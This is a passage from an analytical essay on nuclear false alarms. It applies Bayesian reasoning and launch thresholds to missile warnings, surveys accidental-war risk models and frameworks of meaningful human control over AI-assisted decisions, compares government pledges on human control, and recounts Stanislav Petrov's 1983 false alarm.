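The jump from 0.4% to 58% is correct only if a crisis makes an attack more likely but does not change the rate of false alarms. The second condition is doubtful, because in a crisis crews may report things that they would ignore on a quiet day, and their commanders may require less evidence before treating a report as serious.

In an *Appendix and Supplement* to their work on accidental war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote an earlier book by Bruce Blair, which found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Any two of the three were enough for a "high confidence" assessment. In a tense period, the intelligence might already point towards an attack, so a single false sensor report could be enough to produce that assessment. NORAD also worried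 that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a nuclear crisis an unexplained outage could count as a sign of attack.

It is reasonable to take intelligence into account, and under Bayes' rule it belongs in the odds of an attack before the sensor report. The danger is counting it twice. A president who hears "high confidence" during a crisis might think the sensor evidence is nearly conclusive, then become even more worried because of the crisis, even though the crisis had already contributed to that confidence. To avoid this, the president would need to know which evidence went into the assessment.

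A false alarm can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. An account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm might lead one country to raise the readiness of its forces while it checks the warning. The other country detects this and raises its own readiness, which then seems to confirm the original alarm. The first country's sensors would be detecting real movements, but these would not be independent evidence of an attack, because the false alarm caused them.

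If a crisis made false alarms ten times as frequent, the probability that a single alarm meant an attack would be about 12%, as in the last column of the table. If false alarms increased in proportion to the danger of attack, an alarm would be no more likely to indicate an attack in a crisis than in peacetime. Public data are not good enough to estimate how large the increase would be. The NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983 cover no crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

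### Reports that should change nothing

A report that is equally likely with or without an attack has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds of an attack. The November 1979 display was such a report once the officers knew that its missiles were simulated.

The rule also gives an idea of how much the empty satellite and radar displays should have counted that day. Suppose working sensors would miss a mass attack only one time in 100 and would almost always show nothing if there were no attack. An empty display would then divide the odds of an attack by about 100. Even in the example of an alarm during a crisis, the probability of an attack would fall from 58% to just over 1%.

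The same test applies to the size of an apparent attack. A country starting a nuclear war would probably fire many missiles, but two of the four high-level alarms of 1979 and 1980 also appeared to show hundreds or thousands of missiles. If half of false alarms and all real attacks look like mass attacks, a warning of a mass attack only doubles the odds that an attack is real. Marsh thought that a massive launch would be stronger evidence than this and that a single missile would be harder to judge. Four cases are too few to give a reliable figure, but they cast doubt on the idea that computers and sensors produce only small false attacks.

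Deception makes the likelihood ratio much harder to judge. Crews can roughly estimate the rate of ordinary faults from past records, but they have no such records for planted false data.

Suppose that, on one day of a crisis, there is a 1% chance of a real attack and a 1% chance that somebody plants a perfect imitation of one on every sensor. If every sensor then reports an attack, and nothing else could have made them all do so, the probability that the attack is real is about 50%. If the chance of a perfect imitation were only 1 in 10,000, that probability would be about 99%. A president would therefore need to know how likely the deception was, and probably nobody could estimate that with any confidence.

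An attacker can also hide an attack by producing no signal. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence in the days before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted. Silence is evidence of an attack if a fleet is more likely to stop transmitting when it is preparing to attack than when it is not.

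### How sure a leader should be before launching

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is under way, but not how high that probability must be to justify a launch. That depends on what would happen if the leader were wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way. Let *C* be the cost of launching by mistake, and let *B* be the benefit, if the attack is real, of launching now rather than later. Launching now brings the benefit *B* with probability *p* and the cost *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, it is better than waiting only if:

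*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Rearranging this gives the launch threshold, *p\**:

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a mistaken launch would be as bad as a timely launch would be good, the threshold is 50%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and at 999 times, it is 99.9%. The leader should launch only if the odds of an attack are greater than *C* to *B*.

The cost *C* would probably be a nuclear war. The benefit *B* is mainly the use of land-based missiles that the country might otherwise lose. It does not include stopping the warheads already on their way. Some people would value using the missiles highly, for instance because they might destroy weapons that the attacker had kept back. Others would think that this added little to the damage the submarines could do. These people could agree completely about the sensor evidence and still disagree about whether to launch.

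*B* also changes from minute to minute. At the first briefing, about seven minutes before the deadline in Blair's timetable, launching immediately has almost no advantage over waiting for the radars, so the threshold is close to 100%. It falls only as the deadline approaches and waiting starts to put missiles at risk.

Only one of the nine probabilities in the table reaches a threshold of 99%, and it assumes a crisis, a confirming second sensor, no common cause and no increase in false alarms. None reaches a threshold of 99.9%.

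The same formula applies to protective steps. If the benefit of having bomber crews start their engines in a real attack is 1,000 times the harm of doing so in a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%. A peacetime alarm from one sensor, which puts the probability of an attack at 0.4%, would be enough. This supports Hart and Goldwater, who called the start-up in June 1980 prudent. A protective step does more harm if the other country can detect it and might mistake it for preparation for an attack, especially in a crisis.

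### What the published models have found

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (1985), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, and Neu compared four policies, from launching on a first warning to launching only after warheads had landed. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond, either because the warning system had failed or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They described their analysis of how well the retaliatory forces would survive as very crude, which is a serious limitation because the benefit of launching early depends on what would survive if the president waited.

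*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, treats probability as a degree of belief, which an observer revises as signals arrive. Blum and Paté-Cornell later developed a fuller model for an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more information. The analyst revises the probability of each possible stage of a crisis, projects how the crisis might develop, and weighs the harm from a false alert against the harm from warning too late. The model can represent the credibility of each source separately. If a source turns out to be unreliable, all its signals lose their value together, as one would want for signals with a common cause.

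In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from warning to launch to find out how often a false alarm might lead to a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide in a crisis unless they were prepared to launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis. Michael Wallace told Banner (1986) that they focused on crises because he thought the system had too many locks in peacetime for a mistake to cause a full nuclear exchange, but "during a crisis, they take the locks off".

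The 50% is the chance of a dangerous false alarm if there is a long crisis and leaders are ready to launch on warning. It does not include the chance that such a crisis happens. Marsh had criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. The assumption about retaliation matters more, because a president who has run out of time to check a warning can still choose not to launch.

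*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) contains the most detailed public model. It covers the United States and Russia and uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. In the model, false alarms arrive independently and at random, and a false alarm causes a war only if it becomes serious enough to reach a leader who then launches. Its false-alarm rates come from NORAD's 1977–1983 figures, and it assumes that Russia's system worked in much the same way. It puts the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6%, with 2% the most likely, and assumes that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

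Their average estimate was a 2% chance per year of a launch in response to a false alarm, and their median estimate was 0.9%. 90% of their results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

In this model, a false alarm becomes dangerous if nobody resolves it before the deadline for a decision. Most alarms are assumed to end quickly, but a few to last much longer. With the central values for the United States in a crisis, an alarm takes 3.5 minutes to resolve on average. There are about 20 minutes to decide on a response to land-based missiles, and only about 0.3% of alarms would last that long. For submarine missiles, there are just over three minutes, and about 40% of alarms would last that long. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly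 risk in the model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

The weakest input to Barrett and colleagues' risk estimate is the probability that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm. No leader ever has, and the researchers knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered it, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. For alarms outside a crisis, they used a formula based on that one case, which gives an average probability of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so for those alarms they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of one in two. Both figures seem high for a decision that could start a nuclear war. If the true probabilities were a tenth as large, the estimated risk would also be about a tenth as large.

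The historical record is only a weak check on the result. This check rests on the assumption that the warning systems worked in roughly the same way for the 37 years to 2012. If the yearly risk had been 8%, the chance of getting through those years without an accidental war would have been less than 5%, so a figure that high is hard to defend. But at 2% a year, the chance would have been about 47%, so we cannot tell from the absence of such a war so far whether the risk is 2% a year or a hundredth of that.

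### Can anyone state such probabilities in a crisis?

One objection to this approach is that a president would not know the chance of an attack that day, and might pretend to know it because the formula required a number. Experts disagree widely about such figures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) mentions one set of forecasts of a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. The highest, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. Carnegie also found extreme uncertainty in its own research, and attributed it mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works rather than to flaws in forecasting as a method.

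The objection is strong enough to rule out having a president calculate a probability in the few minutes available and launch if it exceeds the threshold. In the example, the confirmed warning with a common cause raises the chance of an attack that day from 0.001% to about 1%, or from 10% to more than 99%. Reasonable people might hold either starting estimate during a crisis, and the sensor data cannot show which is right.

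The rule is still useful for working backwards from a launch threshold to how likely an attack must have seemed before the warning. If the threshold is 99%, an alarm from one sensor in the example justifies a launch only if an attack that day already seemed about 42% likely. If a second sensor confirms the alarm, and 10% of false alarms have a common cause, the figure is about 7%. Even without a precise forecast, a president can tell that nobody in the government thought, an hour earlier, that there was a 42% chance of a nuclear attack that day.

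A surprise attack is, by definition, one that nobody thought likely, so a leader who follows the rule will sometimes fail to launch during a real attack. The threshold already accounts for the harm of that failure through *B*. A leader who wants to launch on weak evidence for fear of a surprise attack must think either that the benefit of launching early is very large or that a mistaken launch would not be so bad.

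The reason a probability is uncertain also matters. The National Academies distinguish randomness, such as whether a sensor will give a false alarm on a particular day, from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing an adversary's intentions. Research or intelligence can sometimes reduce a lack of knowledge, so waiting for more information may be worthwhile if there is time. Two presidents might both put the chance of an attack at 70%, one because of well-understood sensors and the other because of a guess about the enemy. The formula gives both the same answer at the deadline, but five minutes earlier the president who is guessing has more reason to telephone the other country's leader.

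Some of the numbers can be estimated before a crisis. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to them. Hellman acknowledges that applying this method to nuclear deterrence is much harder and needs a lot more research. Military staff could still measure how often each sensor gives a false alarm, how long the alarms last and how often two sensors are wrong together. Outsiders cannot check such figures for the American system today because NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s.

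## What makes a launch decision a meaningful human judgement

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep nuclear weapons, or decisions about using them, under human control. These promises differ greatly in what they require. A president who approved a launch whenever the warning display showed an attack would still satisfy some of them, because a human would have given the order.

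A meaningful human judgement is, roughly, a decision by a person who has the information, time, understanding and authority to decide otherwise. Experts dispute the exact conditions. The dispute matters when sensor information is corrupted, because a leader may have plenty of information, think carefully about it and still be wrong about whether an attack is happening.

### Terms for the human role

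Most of the vocabulary for discussing meaningful human judgement comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on.

A *human in the loop* must authorise an action before it can happen. A *human on the loop* supervises an automated action, which goes ahead unless they stop it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) takes its definition of a human in the loop from a 2012 Defense Department text. The difference matters most when a leader hesitates. Nothing launches if a president in the loop cannot decide, whereas missiles would launch if a president on the loop did not object in time, so a dropped telephone line could cause a nuclear war. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*,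 add that people are more prone to trust a machine too much when they can only override it.

*Human control* is the loosest of these terms. States have no shared definition of it, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Some may mean a human in the loop and others a human on the loop. In talks on autonomous weapons, states generally agree that control means being able to intervene. A 2024 UN report on those talks lists what an operator needs, including enough information, the ability to limit the targets and area of an attack, and the ability to switch the weapon off. An operator can't switch off a ballistic missile in flight, so any human control over a missile strike has to come before the launch.

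The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon prefers this wording to "in the loop", which the wording's defenders think misleadingly suggests that someone steers a weapon all the way to its target. The United States still uses "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, and Su and colleagues treat the judgement standard as less demanding. In one respect it seems more demanding, since a person can authorise a strike without judging anything. But the directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate", and it concerns what a system must allow people to do rather than what they actually do.

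Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the autonomous weapons debate more than a decade ago. The word "meaningful" excludes nominal control, such as that of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), is the best-known attempt to define the phrase. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this into two conditions on a whole arrangement of people, computers and weapons.

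The first condition is *tracking*. The arrangement must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved. For the facts, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to a missile warning, tracking the facts would require that:

- if no attack were under way, a leader using the warning system would not believe that one was;
- if an attack were under way, the leader would believe it.

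The two requirements, a low chance of believing a false alarm and a high chance of recognising a real attack, correspond closely to the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio of Bayes' rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for how reliable the system has to be, rather than demanding perfection.

A system can give good results for a long time while tracking the wrong thing. One computer program, for example, learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed very accurate, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The Mount Hebo radar had a similar weakness, because it detected objects on a missile-like path whether or not they were missiles.

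Tracking moral reasons is harder to define. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later refinement that separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones. A president's close reason might be the intention to launch now, and the more distant one a policy of retaliating only if attacked. During a false alarm, launch crews could carry out the intention perfectly and violate the policy. The same paper reports an argument that the system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, a launch system that exactly followed an order a president gave out of panic would not be under meaningful control.

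The second condition is *tracing*. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states that the system's behaviour and possible effects must trace back to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person need not be the one who acts at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver who may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also discuss a pilot, who should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot could not have known about a fault, responsibility may pass back to the engineers or inspectors.

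By the same reasoning, a president has a duty to learn, before a warning arrives, how the warning system can fail. A president who first hears the phrase "high confidence" ten minutes into a warning may not know that it meant little during the Mount Hebo alarm.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful control, but an arrangement that meets them can still serve bad ends. The conditions also leave room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant.

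### Control over advice

A missile warning system provides information to the people who decide whether to launch. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that meaningful control should extend to such systems when they use AI, because a person can keep the formal power to decide while having no practical way to question the advice. They call this a "procedural façade of control".

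Their condition has four parts. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are true, form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter what it provides. None of these abilities is specific to AI. A president listening to a commander's briefing needs all four, although AI may make them harder to exercise in the time available.

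The condition is based on an idea in Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier paper, which gives humans three jobs in controlling weapons. They must catch failures that the machine would miss, be legally accountable if something goes wrong, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision about taking life. Amoroso and colleagues think the first job matters most for systems that give advice. If the person who signs the order cannot catch a false warning, their signature does not make the control meaningful.

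### Five presidents

Suppose five presidents each receive a warning of a mass missile attack. Each has seven minutes, the sole authority to launch, and a working telephone line to the advisers. Each understands how the warning system works and is ready to answer for the decision.

All five presidents meet several of the standards. They are all in the loop, because nothing launches without their order. They all satisfy tracing, because they understand the system and accept responsibility. They would probably also meet the Pentagon's standard, if it applied to presidents, since the system gave each of them the same opportunity to judge. Their results differ under tracking and the extended account.

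| The president... | Follows the facts? | Follows the relevant reasons? | Would catch a false warning? | Meaningful judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves whatever the screen says | Only when the screen is right | Only the designers' reasons | No | No |
| tosses a coin | No | No | Only by luck | No |
| applies a written rule | If the rule covers them | If its authors foresaw them | If the rule includes a check, or the president can depart from it | Yes, if the president considers whether the rule fits |
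| reasons well from a false picture | No | Yes | Only if some evidence could reveal the error | Yes, but mistaken |
| ignores every sensor | No | Only with a good reason for ignoring them | Yes, but would also dismiss a true one | Only with such a reason |

A president who approves whatever the screen shows has left the decision to the people who designed the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly allow for this, because under their tracking condition the reasons a system tracks may belong to designers or legislators instead of the operator. With an excellent warning system, this president might therefore meet the condition while adding nothing to the decision. But on 9 November 1979, when test data on the screens showed an attack that did not exist, the same president would have accepted it as real.

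The extended account explains what is missing, provided we add that a meaningful judgement requires leaders to actually think about the evidence. As it stands, the account requires only that they be *in a position* to check a warning. If this president had no time to check, the arrangement was at fault. But if the president had time and didn't use it, the arrangement meets the account's requirement and the failure is the president's.

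Something like this may have happened in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues discuss news reports, based on anonymous Israeli sources, about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people as targets. One source said human staff acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If these reports are accurate, a human approved each bombing but exercised very little judgement.

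**The president who tosses a coin** clearly fails tracking, since the coin would land the same way whether or not missiles were coming. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a coin toss as an example of owning a decision, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter this way cannot blame the coin. This president is fully responsible for a launch without having judged whether to launch, so a promise that some human will be responsible does not guarantee that any human will exercise judgement.

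Nobody could know within seven minutes that the evidence was exactly at the launch threshold, so the president couldn't use that to justify flipping the coin. One might defend the coin at the threshold because the arguments would be exactly balanced and it wouldn't matter which option the president chose.

**The president who applies a written rule** is harder to classify, because someone may have judged carefully when writing the rule. Similarly, the Dutch government has taken the position that commanders using conventional weapons can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that circumstances can change after the planning. A launch rule has the same weakness. Suppose the rule is to launch if satellites and radars both report a hundred missiles. It won't cover a call from the other country's leader explaining what has happened unless its writers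 anticipated one.

Following the rule can still be a meaningful judgement if the president considers whether the rule was meant for this kind of case and is free to set it aside. A president who applies it mechanically is closer to one who acts on whatever the screen shows, although the people who wrote the rule had more than seven minutes to think.

A president might ignore every sensor for a good reason or for none. One who refuses to look at the displays because of a hunch that the enemy would never attack has made no judgement about the warning. But another might have decided long before that a mistaken launch would be so terrible, and the benefit of launching early so small, that no sensor report could justify a launch. For that president, the only relevant fact is whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Waiting is then a considered decision, even though it does not depend on the sensor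 data. Whether a leader is obliged to weigh that data is a separate question.

A president who ignores the sensors and launches has no such defence. Only an attack could justify the launch, and without other evidence of one, the decision to launch would have no connection to whether an attack was happening.

### Does false information defeat judgement?

The remaining president reasons well from false information. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, this launch is not under meaningful control, because the president would believe in the attack whether or not it was real. As a military example, they say that a British naval system in the Falklands War classed an incoming Argentine missile as friendly because allies used the same type. The commanders wanted to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system could not carry out that intention because it had misclassified this one.

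The president may still have exercised judgement. When a juror convicts an innocent person because of expertly forged documents, the trial has failed badly, but the juror has still weighed the evidence and would have voted differently if someone had exposed the forgery. Similarly, if a report of empty radar screens would have stopped the launch, the president was responding to evidence, and the problem was that the evidence was false.

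So control and judgement do not always occur together, because control depends on the whole arrangement, including the sensors, while judgement depends on what the person does with the information they receive. A person who receives corrupted information usually still makes a judgement, but a mistaken one.

Deliberate deception is the most serious challenge to this view. A deceiver who can choose what the president sees may be able to choose what the president does, and it seems odd to call that the president's own judgement. Fischer and Ravizza's theory excludes some manipulated decisions, such as those produced by brainwashing. In two examples from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a driver may escape blame for a crash because somebody secretly tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea. Only the drug impairs the driver's ability to make decisions. False sensor data is more like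 the tampered brakes, because it leaves the president's reasoning intact even though it moves much of the responsibility to the deceiver.

However, a president who hears only "attack confirmed", and cannot ask which sensors detected it, has almost nothing to judge except whether to trust the speaker. A president who has been told that the displays may be faulty, and launches without asking about it, has failed to judge available evidence. And if the president neglected for years to learn how warnings go wrong, then under tracing some of the blame would fall on that neglect, even if the president made no mistakes in the final seven minutes.

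A leader can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a standard philosophical example in which a tennis fan watches Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final, not realising that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. Federer then wins this year's final too. The fan's belief that Federer is champion is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. Senators Hart and Goldwater worried about a nuclear version, in which false data happened to appear just before a real attack. A president who launched because of that data would be right that an attack was coming, but only by luck, since the president would have launched on the same data even if no attack had been coming.

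The law has not settled how to treat a nuclear launch made in the honest but mistaken belief that an attack is under way. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons left room for their use only in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. In a false alarm, there is no attack to defend against. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers have mostly discussed mistaken self-defence in connection with cyberattacks, although a nuclear mistake would have far worse consequences.

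A sincere, well-reasoned launch in response to a false alarm would kill as many people as a careless one. The leader's good judgement is therefore not enough to make the arrangement safe. A promise of human control is worth much more if it also covers how people check the evidence.

### What governments have promised

Official promises differ mainly in which part of the process they cover. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters for false alarms because satellites, radars and assessment conferences inform the president's decision.

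The Arms Control Association has collected the main statements since then. The last two columns below give the most natural reading of each.

| Statement | What humans must control or do | Reaches sensor data? | Covers the final order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, with a human "in the loop" | Yes | Yes |
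| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No | Yes, its execution |
| US national report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions | Yes, less clearly | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Unclear | Yes |
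| US account of the Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | No | Yes, by implication |

Section 1638 is narrower than the 2022 pledge. In it, Congress stated as US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in executing the president's decisions. That would rule out a computer that launched missiles by itself after the president had chosen to strike. But the wording covers only how a decision is carried out, so it would not stop AI from producing the warning that led the president to strike.

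Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement covers the launch decision but not the information behind it. It was still notable because it committed China as well as the United States. In a 2025 white paper, China added that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Neither of these later statements mentions early warning.

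The 2026 national reports for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly repeat earlier positions. France's report recalls its 2022 pledge. The American report keeps "informing and executing" but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The change may mean nothing, but on a strict reading the old wording put a human in the loop for every critical action, while the new wording could allow a single human somewhere in a mostly automated process.

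Donald Trump and Xi have since met twice. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of their September meeting, which include a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no commitment on nuclear decisions. After they met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

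A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so this would cover the final order. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or warning data, and "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Even the promises that cover sensor data are vague. Su and colleagues found that states have not fully specified which actions are critical to informing a decision. The phrase can hardly mean every step, because in 1980 American computers were already comparing satellite signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles without a person approving each comparison. The promise makes more sense if it means that people will examine the results before the president receives them, as the officers in the assessment conferences did.

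That promise could mean little if software did most of the interpreting first. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that when AI agents choose which data to seek and decide how conflicting readings fit together, human judgement at that stage becomes ineffectual. The people in the conference would be examining a conclusion the software had already reached.

None of the statements in the table requires the information to be accurate or the leader to be able to check it. The president who tosses a coin would comply with nearly all of them. The clearest exception is the statement in the Russian report, because a coin toss gives human judgement no decisive role.

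According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried in closed meetings that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Such doubts led the United States to leave the principle of human control out of the version of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it asked other countries to support.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think these promises by themselves create an illusion of safety, because errors can spread through a warning system even with humans in the loop. They would prefer states to agree to keep the chance of an accidental launch below a set limit, for example 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers would then estimate the chance of each failure, such as an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist, backup systems missing the error, or human operators failing to check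 the original data.

This would be a clear improvement because it would focus attention on whether people catch errors. But it would be hard to show that a system meets the target. Even the low end of Barrett and colleagues' range for US–Russian accidental launches is 2,000 times higher than Saltini and Pan's example, and that range is based partly on guesses. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may be impossible, but argue that learning this would show how inadequate the existing promises are.

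### Russia's objection

Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia opposes putting the phrase into international agreements. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia rejected the phrase and several similar ones because international law does not clearly define them. It accepted that human control over weapons using AI is an important constraint and that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force.

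Some analysts suspect that Russia simply wants to keep its options open. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, who said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later. Whatever Russia's motive, the objection deserves an answer, and it is partly right. The standards discussed above give conflicting results for most of the five presidents, so two governments could sign the same promise and understand it differently.

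Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the ambiguity has some value, because it lets governments with different positions start negotiating. The phrase also moves the discussion from exactly when a weapon becomes autonomous, which states have failed to settle, to the more tractable question of what people must be able to do. They try to define the phrase through the three human jobs and more detailed rules for particular weapons and uses. Their proposal shows that a legal definition is possible, though states would still have to agree on one.

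A second reply is that Russia's own wording has the same problem, since neither "human control" nor a "decisive role" for human judgement has an agreed definition. The law of war also relies on broad standards, such as proportionality, which commanders and courts apply case by case. This comparison has limits, because no court could correct a mistaken interpretation in the time between a false alarm and a launch.

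For early warning, negotiators could avoid much of the argument over the word "meaningful" by setting specific requirements. An agreement could state that a human must examine the original sensor readings before anyone reports an attack to a leader, that the leader must be able to ask which sensors detected it, and that no missile will launch if the leader does not respond. Lawyers could define these requirements without first agreeing on a theory of control.

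## What the decision-maker's judgement adds and where it fails

Having a person examine the sensor readings makes a mistaken launch less likely only if that person has a decent chance of noticing when the readings are wrong. A person can sometimes handle a situation that the written rules don't cover because nobody thought of it. The officer on duty may happen to know that a neighbouring country announced a research rocket last month, or may notice that a reported attack makes no military sense even though each reading looks normal. The officer can also doubt the instrument itself, which is hard to write into a rule because a rule for distrusting a computer often depends on readings from the same computer.

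A decision-maker's judgement draws on beliefs held before the alarm, and those beliefs can be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile attack. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, convinced that it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's own computer records showed it climbing.

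### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow where a computer searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The alarm went off shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Petrov later recalled a screen turning bright red, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The computer reported one missile and then four more. Tensions were high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

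No missile had left the ground. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight. An account on armscontrol.ru suggests that there were scattered high clouds over Malmstrom, an air base in Montana with missile silos nearby. Clouds normally scatter sunlight, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite, Cosmos 1382, could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb infrared light. The sensors would have received a bright signal much like that from a rocket's hot exhaust. The account describes this explanation as a guess, though later writers generally accept it.

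Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the reports were false, mainly because the reported attack was so small. Instructors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he remembered thinking, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Daily Kos, *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago*, 2013). He also knew that the warning system was new and not well tested (Messmer, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025).

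Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing unusual. But when Petrov made the decision, they would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon, as the online encyclopedia Encyc points out, and a missile from Montana would have needed many minutes to rise into their view. The lack of radar detections became good evidence of a false alarm only later, when any missiles would have been in view.

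That leaves the number of missiles and the doubts about the satellites. The number could be strong evidence of a false alarm only if Petrov's instructors were right about American plans. Suppose half of false alarms look this small, but only one real attack in fifty would open with five missiles. The small number would then lower the chance of attack from 58%, as in the earlier crisis example, to about 5%. If one real attack in five would open that way, the chance would fall only to about 36%. Petrov had no way to check which assumption was closer to the truth.

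### Did Petrov break the rules?

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass a warning up the chain of command. Messmer writes that Petrov did not report an incoming attack and that his superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's short account, *The Man Who Saved the World*, also describes him as acting "despite protocol".

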